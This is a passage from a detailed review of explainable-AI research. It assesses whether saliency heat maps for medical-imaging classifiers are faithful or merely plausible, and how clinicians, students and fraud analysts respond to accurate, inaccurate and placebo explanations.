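Here Rᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, between 0 and 1, and Sᵢ is 1 inside an outline and 0 outside. This quantity, the Dice loss, is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. If a lesion covers four pixels and a map gives a value of 1 to four pixels, two of them in the lesion, and 0 to the rest, the loss is 1 − (2 × 2)/(4 + 4) = 0.5.

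On 52 OCT scans, Guided Backpropagation was rated significantly better than seven methods and level with the other six, including Deep Taylor. On 81 photographs, it shared first place with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The two methods earned about the same score there even though their maps looked quite different. On the same networks, Guided Backpropagation almost always marked lesions, while SmoothGrad often marked blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One reason for the similar scores is that the team had set the amount of highlighting for each method to the level that best matched the outlines overall, which enlarged the marks around tiny lesions.

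The second measurement, perturbation, does involve the network. The team cut each photograph into an 8 × 8 grid and ranked the 64 patches by how much of the heat map each contained. They replaced the patches with random noise, four at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how fast the network's score for "diseased" fell. If a map marks what the network uses, the score should fall faster than when the patches are replaced in random order.

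The team also ranked the patches by the experts' outlines, as if these were a heat map. For diabetic retinopathy, Guided Backpropagation did best on average, but its lead over seven other rankings, including the one from the outlines, was not significant. The experts knew nothing about the network when they drew the outlines. Their outlines passed because the network happened to use the lesions, and a method that traced lesions without using the network could pass for the same reason. The test was also coarse, because the team compared the rankings after ten steps, when noise had replaced 40 of the 64 patches.

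On OCT scans, where the patches were only 4 × 4 pixels, the experts' outlines did worse than the heat maps. Once noise had covered the outlined fluid, covering more patches in the experts' order lowered the score no more than covering them in random order. The heat-map rankings kept lowering it, apparently because the networks also used the shape of the fovea, the centre of the retina, which the experts had not outlined. Integrated gradients did best, and Guided Backpropagation was not significantly different from it. This is evidence that Guided Backpropagation's maps contain information about the networks that a doctor's drawing lacks.

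This result is only partial evidence of fidelity. The team measured only the score for "diseased", so the test could not detect a method that would draw the same map for "healthy". Noise also produces images unlike any in the training data, which may itself lower a network's score. Guided Backpropagation did badly in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

Ayhan and colleagues discuss the finding of Nie and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation barely responds to the class, and attribute it to the small influence of the last layers. They did not run their own weight-randomisation test. They still recommend the method as a suitable starting point because it did consistently well on retinal images, but they call for more study of its behaviour. They also cite in its favour an earlier pilot by Singh's group, in which three experts rated Deep Taylor and Guided Backpropagation highest. The pilot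 adds little evidence about fidelity, since its ratings and the overlap measure both assess plausibility. Guided Backpropagation also lost its clear lead when the team switched to EfficientNet, a newer type of network whose units do not use the simple cut-off at zero for which the method was designed.

### What overlap with annotations rewards

The Dice loss is calculated only from the heat map and the radiologist's outline, so it doesn't measure whether the map is faithful to the network. For the pneumonia model that relies mostly on a hospital tag, a false map that fills the outline of the cloudy lung has the best possible loss, 0, while an accurate map that marks only the tag has the worst, 1. Anyone choosing between methods on this measure would pick the one that hides the model's reliance on the tag.

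An accurate map can also score lower when the network uses a medically relevant feature that the annotator did not mark. The retinopathy networks of Ayhan and colleagues detected lesions that the experts had not outlined, and every correct highlight of those lesions counted as an error.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, showed that a map can get a good overlap score without explaining anything about the network. They averaged the annotations from their training and validation X-rays into one picture and used it for every patient. This picture depends on neither the network nor the patient's X-ray, so it cannot explain the network's output. They scored it and eight attribution methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises to 1 as a map marks all of the annotated region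 and nothing else.

For pneumonia, the fixed picture scored 0.465, higher than every one of the eight methods except XRAI, which scored 0.519. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but marks whole regions. For pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), the fixed picture scored 0.142 and XRAI 0.224, and no other method was significantly better than the fixed picture. XRAI had the best overlap but failed the weight-randomisation test on both sets of X-rays.

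Guided Backpropagation passed the test in this study, in apparent contradiction of the earlier results, because Arun and colleagues judged it after randomising every layer, including the early ones on which it depends. Its maps changed, but they located pneumonia no better with trained weights than with random ones. The researchers cite the high ratings from Singh's panel as an example of clinicians approving of a method despite such limitations. They also acknowledge that their measure would give a low score to a map that correctly showed a network's reliance on a chest tube. The tube implies that the patient has a pneumothorax, but much of it may lie outside the annotated region.

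For a larger benchmark, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts match one another. Of the seven attribution methods, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the first two radiologists' outlines, but its overlap with them (the shared area divided by the combined area) was on average 24.0% lower than the second group's. On a more lenient measure, whether the hottest point of the map fell inside the outline, it scored 29.4% lower than the second group.

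These averages combine very different results for different findings. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, which tend to be small, and 128.1% higher for consolidation, where air spaces in the lung fill with fluid or other material. The network was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices (AUC 0.969), but the hottest point on Grad-CAM's map fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Each map starts as a 14 × 14 grid that software stretches over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so it may be too coarse to mark a thin tube.

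Grad-CAM is one of the methods whose output changes when a network's weights are randomized. Its overlap scores still fell short of the radiologists', and the scores alone can't explain why. Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor score could mean that the network relies on the wrong part of the image, that the method misrepresents which part the network relies on, or both. A good score is ambiguous too, because an inaccurate method can make a badly trained network appear to rely on the lesion.

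Researchers still rely on this kind of check. *SAIL* (2026), which proposes a new method for explaining networks that read OCT scans, inspects one scan per task to see whether the attribution map falls on retinal tissue and clinically plausible structures. It also computes the share of the attribution that falls in the three highest-scoring retinal layers. A map concentrated in a few layers is easier to read, but it could be concentrated that way regardless of what the network used.

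### Two dermatologists and five techniques

Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues asked whether heat maps match the asymmetry, irregular border and uneven colour that dermatologists look for in melanoma. Two dermatologists, both members of the research team, graded each sign from 0 to 2 in 100 melanomas that a network had classified correctly. They then graded the heat maps of five techniques on similar scales. Equal grades counted as total agreement and a difference of one point as partial agreement.

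| Technique | Total agreement | Partial agreement | No agreement | Dermatologists' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.0% | 53.6% | 6.4% | 1st and 2nd |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36.6% | 51.4% | 12.0% | 2nd and 1st |
| LIME | 35.6% | 54.2% | 10.2% | 5th and 4th |
| Eigen-CAM | 32.0% | 54.4% | 13.6% | 4th and 5th |
| Score-CAM | 30.2% | 54.4% | 15.4% | 3rd and 3rd |

The paper's headline figure for Grad-CAM, 93.6%, adds total and partial agreement together, which is generous on a scale with three grades. Two grades picked at random would match 33% of the time and differ by no more than one 78% of the time. A technique whose maps always received the middle grade would reach 100%. For borders, total agreement ranged from 33% to 39% across the five techniques, barely above the rate for random grades. This comparison is rough because the real grades were surely not spread evenly, but it suggests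 that the maps and the dermatologists agreed much less than 93.6% implies.

The researchers attributed some of the agreement to coincidence. LIME did best on asymmetry, with 57.5% total agreement, because most melanomas are asymmetrical and LIME, which divides the picture into irregular patches, can hardly produce a symmetrical map. Eigen-CAM often marked a rectangle covering the whole lesion, including its border. The dermatologists still criticized both methods, calling LIME hard to interpret and complaining that Eigen-CAM did not separate relevant areas from the rest.

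These specialists preferred Grad-CAM, which passes the weight-randomisation test, and its variant Grad-CAM++, so specialists do not always prefer methods that fail. But their reasons were again about the lesion. One wrote that Grad-CAM outlined it most accurately and better matched the clinically relevant areas. The maps were also likely to look sensible because a separate network had cut away most of the surrounding skin before classification. This left little chance of seeing whether the classifier was prone to use a ruler or pen mark beside the lesion.

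### Radiologists who rejected the maps

Clinicians mostly rate heat maps favourably in questionnaires, though some panels have been much harsher. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports generally positive perceptions of attribution methods, including high ratings for understandability and trust in a study of Grad-CAM with 97 participants.

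*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that recognises a group of inherited muscle diseases in MRI scans. The network combined features from the whole image with features from small patches, and was 94.8% accurate in cross-validation. Seven radiologists with one to nine years' experience examined five of its heat maps, which the team had chosen to include both good and poor matches with a senior radiologist's outlines.

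The radiologists' main complaint was that the maps were too broad. One wrote that there were "too many areas highlighted outside the region of interest", and another had expected the red area to be more symmetrical. A few found individual maps meaningful or fairly useful, but no radiologist agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and two said they tended to distrust it.

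In this case, a test of the network supported the radiologists' rejection of the maps, showing that the maps carried almost no information about which pixels mattered. The team blurred each image in steps, once starting with the hottest pixels and once with the coolest, and measured the gap between the two effects on the network's output. The average gap for the muscle scans was 0.002, where zero means that the order made no difference.

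The radiologists objected to the maps on anatomical grounds, though, and would presumably have objected just as strongly to an accurate map of a network that used broad textures. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues suggest that the network relied on diffuse, edge-based patterns. The radiologists also distrusted the model even though it was usually right and they could not tell whether the network or the maps were at fault.

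The study also shows how much an overlap score depends on who draws the outline. For one of the five maps, 80% of the heat fell inside the senior radiologist's outline, but the share inside the seven radiologists' own drawings ranged from zero to 84%. The team argues against using overlap as the only test of an explanation, partly because of this variation and partly because people and networks reason differently.

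A single radiologist was even less impressed in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*. The radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced each map. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. Grad-CAM responds to a network's weights but did very badly with this specialist, the reverse of Deep Taylor's result.

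In some settings, how plausible a network's maps look may still indicate how well it generalises. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, networks trained to detect glaucoma produced maps that mostly highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria would suggest. On images from other sources, the networks were less accurate and their maps no longer matched those criteria. The researchers suspect that the two are linked, but note that faults in the heat-map methods could have caused the mismatch.

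### How far the ratings can be taken

The Deep Taylor and Guided Backpropagation maps that clinicians rated highly may still have been accurate. The methods failed randomisation tests on other networks. Adebayo and colleagues used the same Inception v3 design as Singh's group, but they tested a version trained on photographs. The network used by Singh's group was 99.3% accurate, so it may well have been using the lesions that the maps outlined.

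None of these panels was asked to identify an inaccurate method. The eye clinicians judged relevance, the dermatologists graded and ranked the maps, and the radiologists reported their satisfaction and trust. No panel compared maps from a trained network with maps from a randomised copy, so the clinicians had no chance to show whether they could tell the two apart.

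## Experiments that vary fidelity and plausibility separately

The clinicians who rated heat maps of the retina had no information about which maps were accurate, so their ratings can't show whether fidelity would have mattered to them. To find out, an experimenter has to vary plausibility and fidelity independently. Han and colleagues did this with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students, using hand-drawn heat maps with invented fidelity scores.

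### Doctors, students and butterflies

The participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to decide which image classifiers to recommend. In one task, the classifier distinguished monarch butterflies from viceroys, which have horizontal lines on the hindwings. In another, it distinguished female monarchs from males, which have black spots on the hindwings and thin veins. The third task used chest X-rays and two lung conditions: lobar pneumonia, which turns part of the lung white, and pneumothorax, which makes part of it darker.

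Han and colleagues used butterflies so that they could choose who would be the expert. Few people can tell a male monarch from a female, but the difference is easy to teach. They taught it to the students and not the doctors, so the students were the experts on that task. They taught both groups to recognise viceroys, which should have removed any difference in expertise. They taught neither group about the X-rays, which the doctors already knew about. If doctors looking at X-rays behave like students who have just learned to sex butterflies, the likely cause is knowledge of the subject rather than something like age or attitudes to software.

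Each task had four images, one for each combination of good or bad fit and high or low fidelity. Participants first classified each image themselves. They then saw a heat map with a very low or very high fidelity score beside it and chose one of five answers from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (2). The researchers told participants that every image came from a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate.

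The fidelity score, called the F-score, is defined for explanations that work as a simple stand-in for the model near one input, as LIME's weighted sum does. It is the share of slightly altered versions of that input for which the stand-in gives the same or nearly the same output as the model. At 0.95 the two agree on 95 of 100 inputs, and at 0.05 on five. Participants read an introduction to the score before they started.

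### How far trust moved

In the table below, the fit effect is a person's trust when the map marked the right place minus their trust when it marked the wrong place. The score effect is their trust when the fidelity score was high minus their trust when it was low. All figures are averages in points on the scale from −2 to 2.

| Readers and task | Fit effect, high score | Fit effect, low score | Score effect, fitting map | Score effect, ill-fitting map |
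|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Taught students, male or female | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Untaught doctors, male or female | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Taught students, monarch or viceroy | 1.63 | 1.47 | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Taught doctors, monarch or viceroy | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 |

All four groups that knew the subject trusted a model much more when its map marked the right place, even when the score beside the map was very low. This did not require medical training, since the students did the same after a short lesson on butterflies.

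Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on plausibility and laypeople on fidelity, but the evidence about laypeople is weak. The students' trust on X-rays changed by only 0.32 and 0.09 points with the fidelity score, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. The claim about laypeople rests mostly on one butterfly task, where the change was 0.80 points.

That 0.80 came from the doctors, who used the score when they could not judge the wings. Misunderstanding the score therefore probably does not explain why they responded to it less on X-rays. Their comments suggest they chose to give it less weight there. One doctor wrote that seeing whether the heat map matched the disease was "more important than any F value stats". A student who had relied on the score for the lungs explained, "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

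The doctors still gave the score some weight. When the map fitted the anatomy, a high score raised their trust by 0.82 points, nearly half as much as the largest effect of fit. Han and colleagues treat this as no effect because its p-value, 0.0026, was above their threshold. With 17 doctors in the analysis, a real effect could easily miss that threshold. The doctors seem to have trusted the inaccurate map somewhat less, but the score warranted a much larger drop.

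### Errors in the statistics

Han and colleagues ran 36 significance tests and corrected for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36. They report the result as 0.0001, but it is about 0.0014. Six of the results they mark as significant have p-values between these two figures, including the untaught doctors' 0.80 (p = 0.00077) and the doctors' 1.11 on X-rays (p = 0.000245). Their marks match the correct threshold, so the 0.0001 is probably a slip, and it doesn't change which results count as significant. The 0.82 is not significant at either threshold.

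A more serious problem is that the p-values for the doctors' fit effects on X-rays seem to result from a copying error. The test statistics for the effects of 1.81 and 1.11 are 5.78 and 4.5, identical to those for the same doctors' smaller effects of 1.25 and 0.95 in the monarch and viceroy task. The p-values also fit the 20 doctors in the monarch and viceroy analysis better than the 17 in the X-ray analysis. The main finding probably holds, because the averages differ between the two tasks and the other three expert groups show the same pattern.

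The selection of laypeople is also puzzling. Han and colleagues write that they kept only laypeople who classified all four images wrongly. Someone guessing between two answers would do that one time in 16, so one or two of the 22 students should have remained for the X-rays, but 18 did. Trust scores are whole numbers, so the students' average differences of 0.23 and 0.32 are possible for a group of 22 but not for one of 18.

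Each combination had only one image per task, so a particular drawing could have been unusually convincing, and better statistics would not fix that. The doctors also varied in their relevant experience. The researchers had emailed every radiologist at one Massachusetts hospital and every doctor at another that specialises in eyes and ears. Five of the 22 who took part misclassified at least one of the four X-rays.

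### Can it be rational to trust an inaccurate map?

Every map was shown with its score, so this experiment tested whether people discount an inaccurate map, not whether they notice that a map is inaccurate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) says that the reader should first learn how the model reached its decision and then judge whether those steps are plausible. A map with a score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the steps, so on this view the reader has little to judge.

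The doctors had some reason to trust every model, whatever its heat map looked like, because they knew that each was 97% accurate. They might also expect an accurate model to use sensible evidence. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that when a model does work in a plausible way, a faithful explanation of it will be plausible too. But these reasons apply to all the models, so they don't justify giving one of two models with equally inaccurate maps 1.11 points more trust because its map marks the lung.

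An invented example shows how much the fidelity score should matter. Suppose a doctor thinks it 80% likely that a classifier uses the diseased part of the lung. An accurate method produces a map that marks that part 95% of the time if the classifier uses it and 5% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the doctor's confidence should rise to 98.7% if the map marks the diseased part and fall to 17.4% if it marks somewhere else, a gap of about 81 percentage points. An inaccurate method marks the diseased part 60% of the time whatever the classifier uses. Its map provides no evidence, so the doctor's confidence should stay at 80% and the gap should be zero.

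In the experiment, 61% of the gap remained when the score was low (1.11 out of 1.81 points). A doctor could justify some gap by doubting the score, but to justify 61% in the example, the doctor would have to think the map was 70% likely to be accurate despite its score. The comparison is rough because trust points are not probabilities, but that is a lot of doubt about a score of 0.05. The best reason for such doubt is that a map seems unlikely to highlight exactly the right part of the lung by accident. However, methods that copy edges can outline anatomy regardless of what the network's later layers have learned, and few doctors would know that.

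By the same reasoning, a high fidelity score should lower an expert's trust when the map highlights the wrong place. An accurate map is then strong evidence against the model, while an inaccurate one leaves open what the model uses. The doctors' trust did not fall (their average difference was +0.11), and they treated an accurate map of a bad model much like a map that showed nothing.

Han and colleagues say that laypeople "correctly" focus on fidelity, but this seems too generous to the laypeople. The untaught doctors could not tell whether a map marked the right part of the wing. A high score meant that the map was accurate, and an accurate map can show that a model is bad as easily as it can show that it is good. The doctors' higher trust makes more sense if they mistook the score for a rating of the model itself.

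People do sometimes use such scores well. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), He, Srinivasan and colleagues asked participants to judge whether an AI model had correctly answered a question about a picture. Participants saw the model's written explanation but not the picture, as many blind users would. A second model listed the explanation's visual claims and checked them against the picture. The explanation's visual fidelity was the share of these claims that the second model confirmed. A separate score measured how well the explanation ruled out other answers.

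In one case, a model misidentified the time in an afternoon photograph as noon. Its explanation mentioned a clock without giving the time and described shadows that suggested midday. The explanation scored 0.50 for visual fidelity and 0.57 for ruling out alternatives, for a product of about 0.29. When He and colleagues showed people this product beside the explanations, the accuracy of people's judgements rose by 11.1 percentage points, and the rate at which they believed wrong answers fell by 15.4 points.

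Visual fidelity measures how well an explanation agrees with the picture, so an explanation could score 1 and still misreport why the model chose its answer. The result still suggests two reasons why the doctors used their F-score less. The people who could not see the picture had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the visual fidelity score. That score was also directly relevant to the question they had to answer, whereas an F-score indicates little about a model's quality until the reader combines it with the map.

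### Sensible and senseless highlights

Han and colleagues had no condition without a heat map, so their results don't show whether the doctors rewarded good-looking maps or penalised bad-looking ones. An earlier experiment suggests that the second effect is stronger. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students the output of an imaginary classifier that labelled photographs as cats or dogs. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so every participant had the relevant expertise.

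The researchers drew red boxes on the photographs by hand. Meaningful explanations marked features such as the eyes, ears and snout, while meaningless ones marked background or nondescript patches of fur. In preliminary tests with 14 people, the researchers revised or dropped any explanation that did not get the intended reaction at least 80% of the time. Each student in the main experiment reviewed 40 labelled photographs with meaningful boxes, meaningless boxes or none. The classifier was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the rest.

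Afterwards, the students predicted whether the classifier would be right about each of 50 new photographs, which they saw without labels or boxes. Those who had seen meaningless boxes expected significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups. They also gave lower percentage estimates of the classifier's accuracy than the group without boxes. They had been able to check all 40 labels themselves, so they had good evidence of its accuracy, but the meaningless boxes still lowered their estimates.

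Students who saw meaningful boxes did not give higher estimates than students who saw no boxes. If doctors react the same way, a sensible heat map may do little more than prevent the loss of trust that a strange one would cause. But each of the six conditions had about ten students, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Nourani and colleagues point out that a meaningless explanation may still be accurate. Their classifier was imaginary, so no explanation in the study was true or false of a model, and the experiment shows the effect of plausibility alone. It also shows that rejecting implausible maps may lead people to underestimate a model whose accuracy they have seen for themselves.

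### When nobody says that the explanation is wrong

Outside experiments, heat maps seldom come with a trustworthy fidelity score, so readers would have to notice an inaccurate heat map on their own. *How do I fool you?* (2019) tested 41 domain experts in roughly this position. Each saw either a model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Experts who saw the model itself found it untrustworthy, but two of the explanations led people to trust it. Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. Knowing that race is an improper basis for a decision lets an expert object when an explanation includes it, but doesn't help the expert detect that an explanation has left it out.

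Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied fidelity without telling participants. The participants, recruited online, labelled 15 tweets as offensive or inoffensive, then labelled them again with a classifier's advice. Some saw four words highlighted in each tweet, either the words that most influenced the classifier or words chosen at random. To check that the two kinds of highlights differed in fidelity, the researchers gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original answers at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

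When the classifier was 76% accurate, participants reported less trust with random highlights (an average of 2.2) than with faithful ones (2.6). When it was 97% accurate, the average was 2.7 with both. People may have examined the highlights more closely after seeing the classifier make mistakes. If so, inaccurate explanations are most likely to go unnoticed when the model is usually right, as all of the models in the X-ray experiment supposedly were.

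But random words also look senseless, so the participants may have reacted to low plausibility rather than low fidelity. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept highlights that look meaningful but misrepresent the classifier.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, used explanations that sounded plausible but had no fidelity. They asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also got an explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. An attentive reader could have noticed that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the AI had supposedly seen only the artist, country and lyrics.

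The people with explanations followed the AI's advice less often but reported trusting it more. They may have followed it less because some of them noticed that the explanations were wrong, but they had also guessed better before seeing any advice (70% correct against 63%), which gave them more reason to keep their own answers. The trust result is uncertain because only 31 people completed the questionnaire. Still, the two results went in opposite directions, so a trust questionnaire may be a poor measure of whether people act on an explanation.

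### Removing domain knowledge

In all these studies, people could react to whether an explanation made sense to them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out by using graphs of a meaningless wandering line. Each of 200 online participants had to predict whether a simulated AI would put each graph in class A or class B. Somewhere along each 200-point line, the researchers had added a peak 30 points wide for class A or a valley for class B. The line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so the one that determined the class was hard to find without the heat map.

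A fully correct heat map marked the 30 points that determined the class, but the reader still had to work out the class by checking whether the line there formed a peak or a valley. For the less correct versions, Baer and colleagues slid the marked region sideways until it overlapped the true one by 85%, 70% or 55%, keeping the colours and general appearance the same. Each participant saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 graphs with feedback about the AI's answer, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

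| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The map became nearly useless at 70% overlap, although it still covered 21 of the 30 relevant points. Reducing the overlap to 55% made little difference. It is unclear from the study whether 85% is worse than 100%. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, but the data are compatible with a loss of nearly 15 points or a slight gain.

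The averages hide a split among the participants. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others did no better than guessing. With maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% of the answers right. So inaccurate maps mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule. Only 12 of the 23 who did well with correct maps could state the rule.

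Baer and colleagues asked people to rate the explanations, but did not ask about trust or whether the heat map was accurate. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, even though both groups were barely doing better than chance. The lower figures suggest that some people sensed a problem, but they don't show that anyone traced it to the heat map. A person who keeps getting the practice questions wrong may conclude that the task is hard.

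The ratings also gave little indication of who had been misled. People who rated the explanations higher tended to predict somewhat better when the maps were fully correct (correlations between 0.28 and 0.43), but the correlations mostly fell to around zero when the maps were less correct. Even at 85% correctness, where some participants still predicted well, their ratings hardly distinguished them from those who did not.

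Participants could tell that the marked region had shifted sideways only if they knew which part of the line mattered, and the heat map was their main way to find out. A radiologist who has only the heat map to show what a model used is in the same position. However, the participants had no relevant expertise, and Baer and colleagues expect that domain expertise could either compensate for an inaccurate explanation or make its effects worse.

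### Knowing the subject and still missing what the model used

Only a few experiments have asked people directly what a model used. In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) had eight people rate the faithfulness of explanations for 100 decisions about hate speech. Their ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with the thesis's measure of true faithfulness. However, that measure was based on words that human annotators had marked as reasons for a label, so it measured whether an explanation agreed with people, which is plausibility. The result therefore doesn't establish that the raters missed real differences in faithfulness.

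*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) used a better standard of truth. The researchers studied the step-by-step text that two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote before answering school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept everything else, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

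Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates, in 50 questions. They could see what the model had written after the deletion. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Neither education nor experience with AI made a noticeable difference. Even when at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was wrong more than half the time.

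These people could easily have solved the problems themselves, and knowing how may have misled them. In one example, a runner does three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week, and the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres. That statement depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally guess that it depended on the sentence that gave the length of a sprint, but deleting that sentence changed nothing.

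## Professionals shown random, irrelevant or shuffled explanations

The doctors who judged X-ray classifiers for Han and colleagues did not have to make decisions about patients. Other researchers have given professionals worthless explanations during tasks closer to their normal work, such as reviewing card payments or setting insulin doses.

### What a placebo explanation controls for

In a drug trial, some patients get a sugar pill, because people often feel better just from being treated. The drug counts as effective only if it does more than the pill. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) points out that tests of new computer interfaces don't usually include such a control.

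An explanation can affect people regardless of its content. Having something to read may make them look harder at the case, and it may make the system seem more open. Comparing people who see only a model's prediction with people who also see an explanation doesn't separate these effects from the effect of the content. Comparing real explanations with placebo explanations, which fill the same place on the screen with worthless content, does. If real explanations do no better than placebos, there is no sign that their content helped.

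The idea goes back to an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said it was because she had to make copies, which is not a reason to go first.

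That excuse was uninformative but not false. Other placebos make a specific false claim about the model, and a specialist can object only to these.

### Three fraud analysts and 3,500 payments

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) ran the most realistic placebo test with professionals, described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They worked with a large online retailer whose model scores every payment from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The retailer's system approves payments below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the payments in between, about 15% of which are fraudulent. An analyst sees the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the card's history, then approves the payment, declines it or escalates it to a senior colleague.

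Three professional analysts, the only ones available for the study, reviewed 500 past payments in each of seven conditions. In the first they saw only the transaction data, and in the second they also saw the model's score. The other five added an explanation of the score, which listed six features, with red for those that pushed the score towards fraud and green for those that pushed it away.

Three of the explanations came from real attribution methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment down each tree and attributes the change in score at each fork to the feature used there. The fourth explanation listed features picked at random from the full set. The fifth listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp, the last two digits of the IP address, or whether the amount contained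 a 4. The researchers checked that these features had no correlation with fraud and gave them random colours.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this job, since an analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the money lost to wrong decisions, which they call percent dollar regret:

regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

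The 4 is the payment plus the customer's expected future business, which is worth three times the payment. Declining a legitimate payment has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, so it costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment. A missed fraud costs three times its value, because it can attract more fraud and penalties from card processors. If the legitimate payments in a batch total $1,000, and an analyst declines a legitimate $100 payment and approves a fraudulent $100 payment, the regret is ($80 + $300) / (4 × $1,000), or 9.5%.

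The researchers assumed that senior colleagues always decide correctly but take ten minutes, so they added 600 seconds for each escalated payment. The fifth column of the table shows the average time without this penalty, which is roughly how long the analysts themselves took.

| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision | Seconds without penalty | Dollar regret | Escalated |
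|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 44 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 38 | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 48 | 9.7% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 49 | 10.0% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 42 | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 49 | 9.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 53 | 9.7% | 1.6% |

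The score made the analysts faster and more accurate but did not significantly reduce the money lost. Adding real explanations did not measurably improve accuracy or dollar regret, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts. The placebo explanations gave much the same results as the real ones.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same task, had more favourable results. Analysts became less accurate when they saw the score, and recovered much of the loss when they also saw an explanation. But half of the payments were fraudulent, and the study had no placebo condition, so even a real gain could have come from having something extra to read.

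### What the analysts noticed

After each decision, the analysts rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were and whether they had enough information. They gave the top confidence rating 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They rated the information 4 or 5 in 54% of cases with the score alone and in 60% to 68% with the real explanations.

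With either placebo explanation, the analysts' confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. The bad explanations also made everything else they were shown seem less adequate. The analysts' ratings of the information fell much further than their confidence, to below their ratings for the transaction data alone, even though they still had all of that data and the score.

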